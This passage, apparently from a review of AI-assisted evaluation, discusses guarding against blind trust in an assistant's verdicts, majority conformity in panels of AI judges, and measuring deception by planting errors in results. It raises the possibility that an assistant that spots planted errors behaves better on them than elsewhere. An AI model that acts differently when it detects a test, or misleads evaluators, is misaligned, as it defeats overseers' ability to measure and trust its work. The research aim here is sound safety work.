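Asking people for their own verdict before they see the assistant's can also reduce blind trust, according to research that Jain and colleagues review. Collecting votes separately keeps evaluators from persuading one another. Carro and colleagues found a possible sign of this danger in panels of copies of a single AI model, where outnumbered judges who were right gave in to the majority more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong. The difference could be due to chance, and it reversed in panels of different models.

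These safeguards can fail without anyone noticing, so developers also need to measure how often the assistant misleads people. They can plant errors in some results, as McAleese and colleagues did, and compare how well evaluators judge those results with and without the assistant. The assistant must not be able to tell that the errors were planted, or it might behave better on those results than on others. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell edited programs from unedited ones and found that small models struggled but larger ones did better.
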